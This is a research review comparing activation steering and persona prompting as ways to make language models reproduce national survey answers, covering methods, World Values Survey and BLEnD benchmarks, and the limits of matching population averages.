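# Activation steering versus persona prompting for simulating national and cultural perspectives

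## The two methods and what counts as a match to a population

Researchers in political science, sociology and behavioural economics have begun to use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, as substitutes for survey respondents. A model that isn't told whom to represent still gives answers that resemble those of some cultures more than others. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell among those of Catholic Europe. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found that three open models behaved much the same when the prompt named no country as when it named the United States.

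Two methods can shift a language model's answers toward those of people in a country such as Vietnam or Mexico without retraining the model. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a member of a country or group, such as "You are a person living in Vietnam". Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it computes.

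The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, asks people how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Without further context, a chat model may reply that it has no personal beliefs, or pick a number near the middle. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) reports that when Qwen-3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was asked survey questions directly, 40% of its responses were 5 or 6 out of 10. Persona prompting puts a sentence such as "You are a person living in Mexico" before the question. A faithful imitation would then choose a number near the top of the scale, where the Mexican average lies. Steering leaves the original text unchanged. Instead, the experimenter adds a vector that represents Mexico, or traditional values in general, at one or more stages of the model's computation.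 If the vector is a good one, probability moves from the middle of the scale towards the top, even though the prompt doesn't mention Mexico.

### How a persona prompt enters the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position. Dozens of layers process these vectors in order, and each layer reads them and adds something to them. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, write each layer's update as a sum:

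new vector at position i = old vector at position i + the layer's output for position i

The layer computes its output from the old vectors at positions 1 to i, so each position can draw on everything before it and nothing after it. The component that fetches information from earlier positions is called attention, and a persona prompt works through it. "You are a person living in Vietnam" puts a handful of extra tokens ahead of the question, and every later token, including each token of the answer, can attend to them. The experimenter never touches the internal numbers.

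Arif and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the point where the answer begins, with and without a country named in the prompt, for 75 countries and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B). Naming the United States changed the residual stream least in all three models. The more a country's name changed it, the more the name tended to improve the answers, with rank correlations between .49 and .65. They also added a sentence that misstated a country's custom to one set of prompts, and only 18.0% of Llama's answers then matched the documented custom. When they blocked later tokens from attending to that sentence in every layer, the figure rose to 58.0%, close to the 58.8% that Llama reached without the sentence. The sentence did not assign a role, but a role instruction also has to affect later tokens through attention.

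A prompt can also indicate a country without asking the model to adopt a persona. Veselovsky and colleagues prepend "I live in Turkey", which describes the user but is still an explicit cue because it names the country. An implicit cue is the language of the prompt alone, which is often too weak to elicit the local answer. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o gave the American answer, orange, but it answered green when the question mentioned Japan.

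Persona prompts come in three main forms. The simplest specifies only a nationality, as in Dang and colleagues' "You are a person born in {country} and live in {country}". It relies entirely on what the model already associates with the country's name.

A survey profile gives the model more detail. For each of ten survey questions, Dang and colleagues took the country's mean answer, found the nearest answer category, and used its wording in a description of one person with a common local name. Their Indian profile, Aarav, is very proud of his nationality, thinks that one must be very careful in dealing with people, and finds abortion rarely justifiable. Converting numbers to words can introduce errors. The profiles describe Soren from Denmark as "Not very happy" and Mateo from Mexico as "Not at all happy", although both populations usually report high happiness. A reversed answer scale would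 explain the mismatch. If a profile prompt does badly, the cause may be an error in the profile rather than a weakness of prompting itself.

The third form is a panel of personas, which, unlike a single profile, deliberately puts variety into the simulated population. Abels and colleagues sample survey respondents from the country they want to simulate, such as Moldova, and turn each respondent's answers on core value questions into short descriptions. They then prompt the model once per respondent and average the predicted answers. Other panels use demographic labels instead of values, and *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tests identities as specific as "Chinese, Buddhist". A panel requires one query per persona, though Abels and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy came with the first few personas.

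### How steering works

Layers communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, and an experimenter can add one too. To find a useful vector, the experimenter writes contrastive pairs: inputs that differ only in the cultural property of interest, for instance the same question with and without "I live in Turkey". The model processes both sets, and the experimenter records the residual stream at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The culture direction is the difference between the two averages:

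v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

During later use, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The averaging is there to remove the topic. A question about breakfast is about breakfast in both members of its pair, so that part cancels, and what survives is whatever differs consistently across pairs.

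Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands, and three pairs gave these activations:

| Question about | With "I live in Turkey" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| a first name | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| a city | (5, 2) | (2, 0) |
| breakfast | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |

Then v = (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1). Suppose a new question that doesn't mention Turkey has the activation h = (1, 3), and the log-odds of the Turkish answer over the American one equal the activation's first number minus 2. Without steering, the log-odds are −1 and the Turkish answer has a probability of 27%. Steering with α = 0.5 gives h′ = (2, 3.5) and raises the probability to 50%. With α = 1, h′ = (3, 4) and the probability is 73%; with α = 2, h′ = (5, 5) and it is 95%. With α = −1, it falls to 5%.

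The second number also changes, from 3 to 5 at the highest setting. If it represents something unrelated, such as how formal the reply sounds, steering towards Turkey has also changed the formality. This happens because the subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. In real models, the layers after the intervention transform the altered vector non-linearly, so doubling α doesn't necessarily double the effect. In Dang and colleagues' three models, the movement levelled off at around α = 0.5 to 0.6.

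Studies differ in at least three experimental choices, one of which is what to contrast. Veselovsky and colleagues compare a question that includes a country hint, where the model gives the local answer, with the same question without the hint, where it gives its default answer. Dang and colleagues contrast two opposed choices in the same dilemma, without mentioning a country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which uses steering as a comparison method, contrasts a persona from the target country who has a trait common there with a persona who has the opposite values.

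Researchers also choose which layers to steer. Dang and colleagues tried every layer in each model, 28 to 36 depending on the model, and kept the four with the strongest effect. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, steered at all layers because they could identify a text's country of origin from each layer with accuracy well above chance.

The strength α doesn't determine the size of the push by itself, because it multiplies a vector whose length varies. In the example above, v is about 2.24 long, so α = 0.2 adds a push of length 0.45. *From Stories to Features* (2026) instead scales v to length 1 and multiplies it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. If that typical length were 10, α = 0.2 would add a push of length 2, more than four times as large. We therefore can't tell whether an α of 0.2 in one study is weaker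 than an α of 1.5 in another without knowing how each study scales its vector.

The choice of α also affects how fair a comparison is. Dang and colleagues chose the value that brought the model closest to the target country's survey position on a held-out set of dilemmas, then tested it on new ones. A prompt that only names the nationality gets no such tuning. Their survey profile has a different advantage, because it lists the country's answers to the questions on which the target position is based. A finding that steering beat prompting therefore means little without knowing which prompt was tested and how much information about the target each method used.

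The two methods also need different access to the model. Persona prompting needs only text input, so prompting studies can include commercial models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, gives country prompts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights. The steering experiments described here used models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, and Dang and colleagues ran theirs in about 18 hours on graphics cards of the size offered on free tiers. As a result, prompting has been tested on much stronger models than steering has. When the internals are accessible, the methods can also be combined, as in hybrid steering, which applies a persona prompt and a culture direction together.

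### Three kinds of culture direction

The literature uses similar language for vectors that stand for quite different things.

A country direction comes from a contrast that names the country, as in the Turkish example. The direction combines whatever the model associates with the country's name, from food and first names to attitudes towards authority. An experimenter needs a separate direction for each country.

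Dang and colleagues built a vector for each of two value axes, one contrasting traditional with secular choices and the other contrasting survival with self-expression. They used the same two vectors for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, and changed only α from country to country. A value axis is cleaner than a country direction, but there is no reason to expect it to encode other facts about a country, such as its food habits.

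Other methods build directions from sparse features instead of taking a plain difference of averages in the residual stream. Khanuja and colleagues get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many thousands, most of them easier to interpret than single neurons. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the model, kept the features that carried the most information about the country, and averaged those features for each country. They then subtracted the average of the other countries and converted the result back into a residual-stream vector. *YaPO* (2026) instead learns its vector by optimisation, adjusting sparse features until the model is more likely to give the wanted answers on a benchmark that covers fifteen cultural contexts. Training can find directions that averaging misses, but it needs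 examples of the right answers.

Activation steering normally applies the same vector to every question, whereas a prompt can affect different questions in different ways. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* suggests that a single direction may be a poor fit for a target with several separate attributes.

### The yardsticks

Most studies of values score models against the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. It has since covered more than 120 societies, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). Recent studies mostly use the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, which has about 94,000 respondents according to *EVALUESTEER* (2025). National samples are modest; after cleaning, *ACE-Align* (2026) has 1,000 respondents for Chile and 2,609 for Great Britain. The questions cover topics including trust,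 religion, corruption, migration and ethical matters such as whether abortion is justifiable. *ACE-Align* counts 23 questions on ethical values and 12 on religion.

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map condenses ten indicators from the survey into two coordinates per country. Dang and colleagues list them with their scales:

| Axis | Indicator | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God | 1 to 10 |
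| | Obedience and faith, or independence, as qualities for children | −2 to 2 |
| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | National pride | 1 to 4 |
| | Respect for authority | 1 to 3 |
| Survival to self-expression | Priority on security or on self-expression | 1 to 3 |
| | Happiness | 1 to 4 |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | Willingness to sign a petition | 1 to 3 |
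| | Trust in other people | 1 to 2 |

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) counts thirteen component variables in the ten indicators. To place a country, it puts every answer on a common scale, averages over respondents using the survey's weights, and weights the components of each axis equally. Dang and colleagues instead use factor analysis, which derives the component weights from correlations between the answers. Distances on different studies' maps are therefore not directly comparable.

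The survey has weaknesses as a test of models. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) point out that models have probably seen both its questions and its published results in training. A model could therefore do well by recalling a published table. They also note that part of the seventh wave's fieldwork took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and cite evidence that the survey's value scales do not measure quite the same thing from place to place outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

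*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measures knowledge of daily life. It uses 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" People from 16 countries and regions answered them, producing 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. In the short-answer format, a reply counts as correct if it appears among the local annotators' answers. Those annotators often disagreed. On average, 3.16 out of five gave the most popular answer to a question. In the multiple-choice format, which is all in English, the wrong options are answers from other countries, so the task is largely to tell countries apart.

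That format is now easy for the best systems. In the shared task *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), two entries scored above 98% overall on the multiple-choice questions from the first version of BLEnD, although GPT-4.1 scored only 77% for Ethiopia, compared with 97% for Britain. BLEnD's questions also name the country, which is an explicit cue. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), which disputes several of BLEnD's assumptions, argues that a test of cultural alignment has to show what a model answers without linguistic help. A related measure is persona adherence, the share of answers that match the country the model has to represent.

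Stories and advice have no answer key, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. Veselovsky and colleagues generated 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, measured how similar the versions were, and had a model rank them for stereotypes and for faithfulness to the culture. Khanuja and colleagues used two judges to score faithfulness, rarity and fluency from 1 to 10. Such judges can be reliable on a narrow task. When Arif and colleagues asked two models whether a piece of advice matched a documented custom, human annotators agreed with the models about 86% of the time. Judging whether a story is faithful to Turkish life is a much less clearly defined task, and a judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the story.

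### Why the right average can be the wrong population

Every point on the cultural map is an average. Suppose that half the people in a country answer 2 on a ten-point question and half answer 8. The mean is 5, which nobody chose. Two models try to simulate them:

| | Answers | Mean | Variance | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | half 2, half 8 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Model A | always 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
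| Model B | half 3, half 9 | 6 | 9 | 0.11 |

By the mean, model A is perfect and model B is off by a point. The last column reverses the ranking. It gives the normalised earth mover's distance, which da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, define for two distributions p and q over K ordered options as

nEMD(p, q) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_k |Σ_{j≤k} (p_j − q_j)|, with k running from 1 to K − 1

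This distance is the average number of steps that respondents would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the largest possible number of steps. Turning the population's distribution into model A's moves everyone three steps out of a possible nine, while turning it into model B's moves everyone one step.

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models replay a 2010 Korean experiment on instant-noodle purchases, whose data were never public. The models followed the broad differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But for the quantity people bought, no model came closer to the human distributions than a baseline that ignored the conditions and always returned the pooled human answers.

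A model can match even the whole distribution while assigning answers to the wrong groups. Suppose the people who answer 2 live in cities and those who answer 8 live in the countryside. A model that assigns 8 to the cities and 2 to the countryside reproduces the national distribution exactly but gets every individual wrong. Da Silva and colleagues therefore score three things separately: how close each group's answers are to the survey, whether groups differ by the right amount, and whether the right groups differ. Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of eliciting the answer, the median score was about 0.83 for closeness and about 0.06 for whether the right groups differ, where 1 is a perfect score on each.

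A bare-nationality prompt simulates one typical person, and so does a fixed vector at a fixed strength. The answers then vary only because the model is uncertain between them, and there is no particular reason to expect that variation to match disagreement among Mexicans. An experimenter who tunes α to a country's position on the cultural map is targeting an average. A sampled panel is at least meant to reproduce the distribution, although Abels and colleagues found that their panels' answers were still less diverse than the human ones before a statistical correction.

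### Country as a stand-in for culture

Nearly all of these studies treat a country as a culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that most used region, language or both as the proxy for culture, and *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) calls country the most common choice in language-technology research. Countries are practical to use because surveys publish national samples and prompts need a short label. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects that this practice flattens ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within borders, and names BLEnD as one example. Most of BLEnD's entries are whole countries, though it separates West Java from Indonesia and has regional entries for Assam and Northern Nigeria. The labels are also not always consistent. Khanuja and colleagues' list of 22 has separate entries for England, Scotland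 and the United Kingdom.

How much this matters depends on how closely values follow nationality, which survey researchers dispute. Wightman and colleagues report that some think values vary far more within countries than between them, while others defend nations as cultural units with a stronger influence than religion or demographic group. Wightman and colleagues' own data support a middle position. They compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how well the models matched that person as 15 social and demographic variables did together, and country and demographics combined explained substantially more than either alone. A national label is therefore informative, at least in Europe, but it leaves out a good deal. An experimenter can add some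 of the missing detail to a persona prompt by writing another clause. Adding it to a country direction requires a new set of contrastive pairs, and a survey with enough respondents in the subgroup to check the result.

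## How well persona prompts reproduce survey answers

Tao, Viberg and colleagues introduced the practice of scoring persona prompts on the cultural map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). They asked OpenAI's models the ten questions used to build the map, converted each model's answers into a position on it, and measured the straight-line distance to the position of each country's real respondents. When the prompt named no country, the models' positions were close together and near those of Western countries. For many countries, naming the country in the prompt brought the models closer to its real respondents, but a gap remained.

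*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The persona prompt, "You are a citizen of X", came before each question. It reduced the distance substantially in all five models, although the distance remained large for some countries.

They then used software to search for a better instruction than the handwritten sentence. One language model proposed instructions, the model under test answered the ten questions with each of them, and the software kept whichever instruction brought the answers closest to the survey positions. They ran the search on 80% of the countries and tested the result on the other 20%. The best search method improved on the handwritten sentence in most of the models when a large model (GPT-OSS-120B) wrote the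 proposals, but the gains were often negligible when a small one (Llama 3.2 1B) did. Searching for an instruction is the prompting counterpart of tuning the steering strength α, and steering studies could run this search too.

How much a prompt helps depends heavily on the target country. The optimised prompt moved GPT-OSS-120B 4.289 map units closer to Jordan but only 0.142 closer to the United States, because the model's default answers were already near the American ones. Gains will therefore be larger in a study of countries far from the model's default than in a study of countries near it, even if the prompt is no better.

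### Where naming the country fails

A persona prompt can also make a model's answers less like those of the target country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores a country on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They simulated 50 respondents for each combination of eight models and six countries, then added up the differences between the simulated scores and the country's real ones. With a persona prompt, the total difference across the six countries fell for seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, whose scores moved further from the real ones for five of the six countries.

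The results are less favourable when broken down by country. Summed over the eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model that Luther and Brown told to be French was closer to the American scores than to the French ones, by an average of 72 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's French persona was 209 points from France and only 60 from the United States. Telling these models to be French may just make them answer like a generic Westerner. A country can therefore be difficult to simulate even if it isn't culturally remote from the model's default.

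In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) ran the broadest test, giving ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a country's perspective. Their 2025 preprint reports 332,640 responses. The instruction moved answers somewhat towards the named country, but it didn't remove a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

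They also found that an explicit cultural perspective helped more than asking in the local language, and that doing both was no better than giving the perspective in English. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report the opposite about combining the two. They tested eight models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Their score is 1 minus the normalised earth mover's distance, so 1 is a perfect match. The averages over the eight models for two of their ten countries were:

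| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and five real answer distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Here the local language helped about as much as the persona did, and using both gave roughly the sum of the two gains. The studies may conflict because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had models pick one option, while Liu and colleagues had them state what percentage of people would choose each. Changing the language could shift those percentages without changing the most likely option. Neither study tested this explanation, so it's unclear whether a persona prompt has to be in the local language to work well.

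The averages also hide large differences between models. For China, in English, the persona raised GPT-5's score from 0.835 to 0.895 but GPT-3.5's only from 0.782 to 0.785. For Germany, the persona slightly lowered the score of Aya-23-35B, an open multilingual model.

Results are just as mixed for small models, which matter most here because steering studies use them. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote dilemmas in which a personal preference conflicts with a local custom, such as keeping one's shoes on in a host's home. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate, then asked six models the same questions, with and without a persona that specified country, age and gender. The error below is the average gap between the model and the participants in how often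 they let the preference win:

| Model | Error without persona | Error with persona |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.278 | 0.217 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.188 | 0.146 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini got slightly worse, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. In the table, the persona helped the two models that started far from the human answers and hurt the one that started close. If a steering vector beats a persona prompt on a model like DeepSeek-7B, the researcher should also check whether the vector beats no prompt.

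### Describing the user, playing a role and forecasting

So far, this report has used "persona prompt" for several different kinds of prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three of them. A user prompt describes the person asking ("I am from Jordan"), a persona prompt assigns the model a role ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), and a forecasting prompt asks for a prediction ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?").

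The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four commercial or very large models. It covered 13 combinations of language and country: Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic; Britain, Kenya and the United States in English; Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish; Canada in French; India in Hindi; Russia in Russian; and China in Chinese. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the distribution of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted that from the distance of the model's answer to the plain English question. Positive scores mean that the prompt brought the model closer to the country:

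| Model | User prompt | Persona prompt | Forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

These numbers look small partly because the models gave one answer to each question, while the human answers were spread over several. If 62% of Jordanians say yes and 38% say no, the best single answer is still 0.38 away from the human distribution. The forecasting prompt cut GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, but single answers could never have brought it to zero. Gemini's score also needs a caveat, because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions.

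Forecasting beat role-play in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. The user prompt may have been weak partly because of the rest of the wording. In every condition, the English version told the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it wasn't sure. A model given "I am from Jordan" can reasonably take this as a request for its own opinion, which doesn't depend on where the user lives.

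The study also has some bearing on the dispute about language. Translating the question without naming a country made three of the four models slightly worse and Gemini slightly better. That fits Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's result better than Liu and colleagues'. Here too, the models had to choose among fixed options.

All four models did best on religion and much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, roughly recovered the order of the countries from most to least religious, but it greatly overestimated trust among Indians and missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents. The models also did better with Jordan, Egypt, India and China than with Britain, Canada and the United States. For those last three, Qwen's forecasts were further from the human answers than its default answers were. Prompts seem to reproduce broad, well-known contrasts between countries, but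 they handle smaller differences among Western countries badly. Luther and Brown's French personas fit that pattern.

Prompt wording matters for any comparison with steering because some steering studies use prompts that describe the user. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* lists Khanuja and colleagues' steering paper among the works that do this, and Veselovsky and colleagues' prompt "I live in Turkey" is another example. On GPT-5.4, switching from the user prompt to the forecasting prompt made the improvement about ten times larger, without any access to the model's internals. A steering vector that outperforms "I am from Jordan" could therefore still do worse than a better-worded prompt.

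This ranking of prompts on survey questions may not carry over to those steering studies, which measure cultural knowledge and story writing, where it is natural to mention the user's location. The ranking may also differ in small models, so the best wording for GPT-5.4 may not be the best for an 8-billion-parameter model. The study included Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model about as large as the ones in steering studies. Averaged over Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the user prompt improved its answers by 0.011 and the persona prompt by 0.004, while the forecasting prompt made them worse by 0.022. With YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a Russian model, role-play scored 0.020 for Russia and forecasting scored 0.010.

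### Personas built from real respondents

Abels and colleagues built panels from survey respondents, replacing the country label with value-based personas. They scored these panels on survey questions they hadn't used to write the personas. They tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Gemini, on the United Kingdom and nine countries at the outer edge of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan, Sweden and Colombia.

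In most combinations of model and country, the panels of value-based personas had lower error than a generic prompt, a prompt that named the country, or a panel of demographic profiles. These three alternatives did reasonably well for the United Kingdom but much worse for countries such as Ghana, where the value-based panels reduced error the most.

Further tests suggest why the panels work. Turning a respondent's answers into descriptive text worked much better than giving the model the raw answers as examples. Adding nationality reduced the error a lot for demographic profiles but only modestly for value descriptions, which already seem to give the model most of what it would otherwise infer from the country's name. A value description is therefore better than a country label when the label evokes the wrong associations, as "French" apparently did for Luther and Brown's models.

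A value-based panel needs individual survey data from the target country, so it can't be built for a population that nobody has surveyed. All three alternatives were prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary statistical model would do with the same answers. Larger models tended to make better use of value descriptions, whereas size had no clear effect on prompts that only named the country. Value-based prompting, the strongest form, may therefore lose some of its advantage on the small models used for steering.

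### Variety within the simulated population

A value-based panel also produces more varied answers than a country prompt, but the variance remains well below that of real respondents. The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature T, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities. On an ordered scale this usually drags the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second term that pulls it back:

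q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is the option's number on the scale, and β is the value that keeps the average unchanged.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 80% and 5% to options 1 to 5. The average answer is 3.84 and the variance is 0.37. Setting T to 2 raises the variance but lowers the average to 3.54. The second term restores the average to 3.84, giving probabilities of 2%, 7%, 15%, 57% and 19% and a variance of 0.81. The researchers choose T for each question by fitting it to the human answers on all the other questions. The corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones.

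This fixes the amount of disagreement, but T contains no information about who disagrees with whom. Da Silva and colleagues tested whether simulations reproduce that pattern, using prompts that described up to 687 groups by country, sex, age, education, employment, marital status and survey year. The questions covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. For every pair of groups, they calculated the distance between the two groups' answers, once in the survey and once in the simulation. The structure score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as zero.

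The median structure score is 0.06, as reported earlier. Even the 0.83 for closeness is less impressive than it sounds, because a baseline that ignored the group descriptions and predicted the same average distribution for everyone was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. The models scored well on closeness because most groups are near the overall average.

Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether the groups differed by the right amount. Of the 52 combinations that used models without cultural fine-tuning (leaving out an older reference model), 43 made the groups too similar and nine made them too different. Only one of those nine reached a correlation above 0.1 with the real pattern. Many of the survey groups must be small, so even a perfect simulation would probably score below 1 on structure, but small samples are unlikely to account for a median of 0.06.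 The prompts were all in English and covered only five countries, so other populations might give better results.

Borah and colleagues found a similar weakness in their tests with dilemmas. Of the six models, GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often. It also had the highest correlation between how divided its personas were and how divided people were, but that correlation was only 0.24. People disagreed most about situations set in their own country, so the task is hardest when personas simulate, for example, Indians answering questions about Indian customs.

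Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. When Da Silva and colleagues trained six models on Mexican survey answers, the models moved 0.038 closer to the centre of those answers, but their overall score for representing groups within Mexico fell by 0.010. That score combines closeness, amount of variation and structure. A steering vector that shifts every answer towards the Mexican average could fail in the same way.

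### What a fair prompt baseline would contain

To show that a steering vector makes an 8-billion-parameter model answer more like Jordanians than a prompt does, a researcher should compare it with at least a role-play prompt and a forecasting prompt, each in English and Arabic. The researcher should choose among these prompts using questions that aren't in the final test, as they would when choosing the steering strength α. Each wording also needs a few paraphrases, because answers can change with the format of the prompt.

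Both methods should have the same information about Jordan. If the steering vector comes only from the country's name, a prompt with only the name is a reasonable comparison. If the researcher tuned α to Jordan's position on the cultural map, they should also tune the prompt to that position with an automatic search like the one Eren and colleagues ran. If the vector was built from individual survey answers, it should be compared with a panel of value-based personas.

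To support a claim about the whole population, and not only its average, a researcher needs more than one fixed persona. They could use a panel of personas or ask the model to state the percentages directly, as Liu and colleagues did, and they should score differences between groups separately. The results also need two baselines, which take almost no effort to produce: the model's answers with no country in the prompt, and a single pooled human distribution used as the prediction for every group. The no-country baseline would have revealed the personas that made DeepSeek-7B worse, and da Silva and colleagues' models almost never beat the pooled one.

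## Value dilemmas scored against the World Values Survey

In a June 2026 study, Dang, Kieu and Masud tested persona prompts and hybrid steering on the same models with the same questions. The researchers tried to move Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B to the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the cultural map. The first version, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, May 2026), had no hybrids and no significance tests.

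### From survey questions to dilemmas

Neither version scores steering on the survey questions. Dang and Masud asked the models those questions directly, and many of the answers were unusable. Llama refused 10% of the questions when the prompt named only a nationality, and 30% when the prompt described a person from the country in detail. Qwen answered every question, but many of its answers stayed near the middle of the scale regardless of the cultural information in the prompt. Dang and Masud left Gemma and Llama out of their chart of distances for direct questions because refusals and neutral answers made a valid score impossible.

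The researchers therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the ten survey questions behind the map into dilemmas. The question about the importance of God, for example, became a case about a company that wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Option A is to support the policy and option B is to oppose it. The full set has 600 dilemmas, 200 each about family, work and the law. The researchers used 300 to build and tune the steering vectors and kept the other 300 for the final test.

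The model doesn't have to write an answer. Each dilemma ends by asking the model to choose A or B, and the researchers read the raw scores that the model gives to those two tokens. If z_pos is the score of the secular or self-expressive option and z_neg is the score of the traditional or survival option, the model's position on that dilemma is

P = e^(z_pos) / (e^(z_pos) + e^(z_neg))

Scores of 3 and 2, for instance, give P = 0.73. The researchers assigned the two values to A and B at random, so a general tendency to answer A should cancel out.

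They then average P over the dilemmas for each survey question and convert the average to the question's original scale. For example, the question about the importance of God uses a scale from 1 to 10, so a model that gives the religious option an average probability of 0.7 scores 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. Factor analysis turns the ten scores into two coordinates, and the error is the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's.

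This avoids the refusals, but the researchers changed the question and the scoring at the same time. They didn't test the original survey question scored by the probabilities of the digits 1 to 10, so it's unclear whether the dilemmas helped or whether reading probabilities would have been enough.

All three models scored as more secular and self-expressive on the dilemmas than on the direct questions. Dang and colleagues think this reflects the models' underlying preference, which neutral answers had hidden. The difference could also come from the dilemmas themselves. A devout employee might well support elective holidays, for example because they would make room for several religions. If the dilemmas make every model look more secular than it is, they also increase how far a method has to move a model to match a more traditional country.

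### Whether people answer both the same way

The countries' positions come from survey answers, while the models' come from dilemmas. If people in a country rate the importance of God at 7.3 on average, they wouldn't necessarily choose the religious option 70% of the time.

Dang and colleagues tested whether people's survey answers were related to their choices in the dilemmas. Each of 65 Vietnamese participants answered the ten survey questions and 30 of the dilemmas, three for each question. For six of the ten questions, answers and choices were significantly related in at least one of two tests, a rank correlation and a logistic regression. The rank correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for the qualities children should learn. Abortion had a rank correlation of only 0.07 but was significant in the logistic regression.

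The sixth question, on trust, had a correlation of −0.30. If the researchers scored trust in the same direction as the other questions, people who trusted others more chose the trusting option less often. That would be a reason to doubt the trust dilemmas, and it would mean that only five questions passed in the expected direction.

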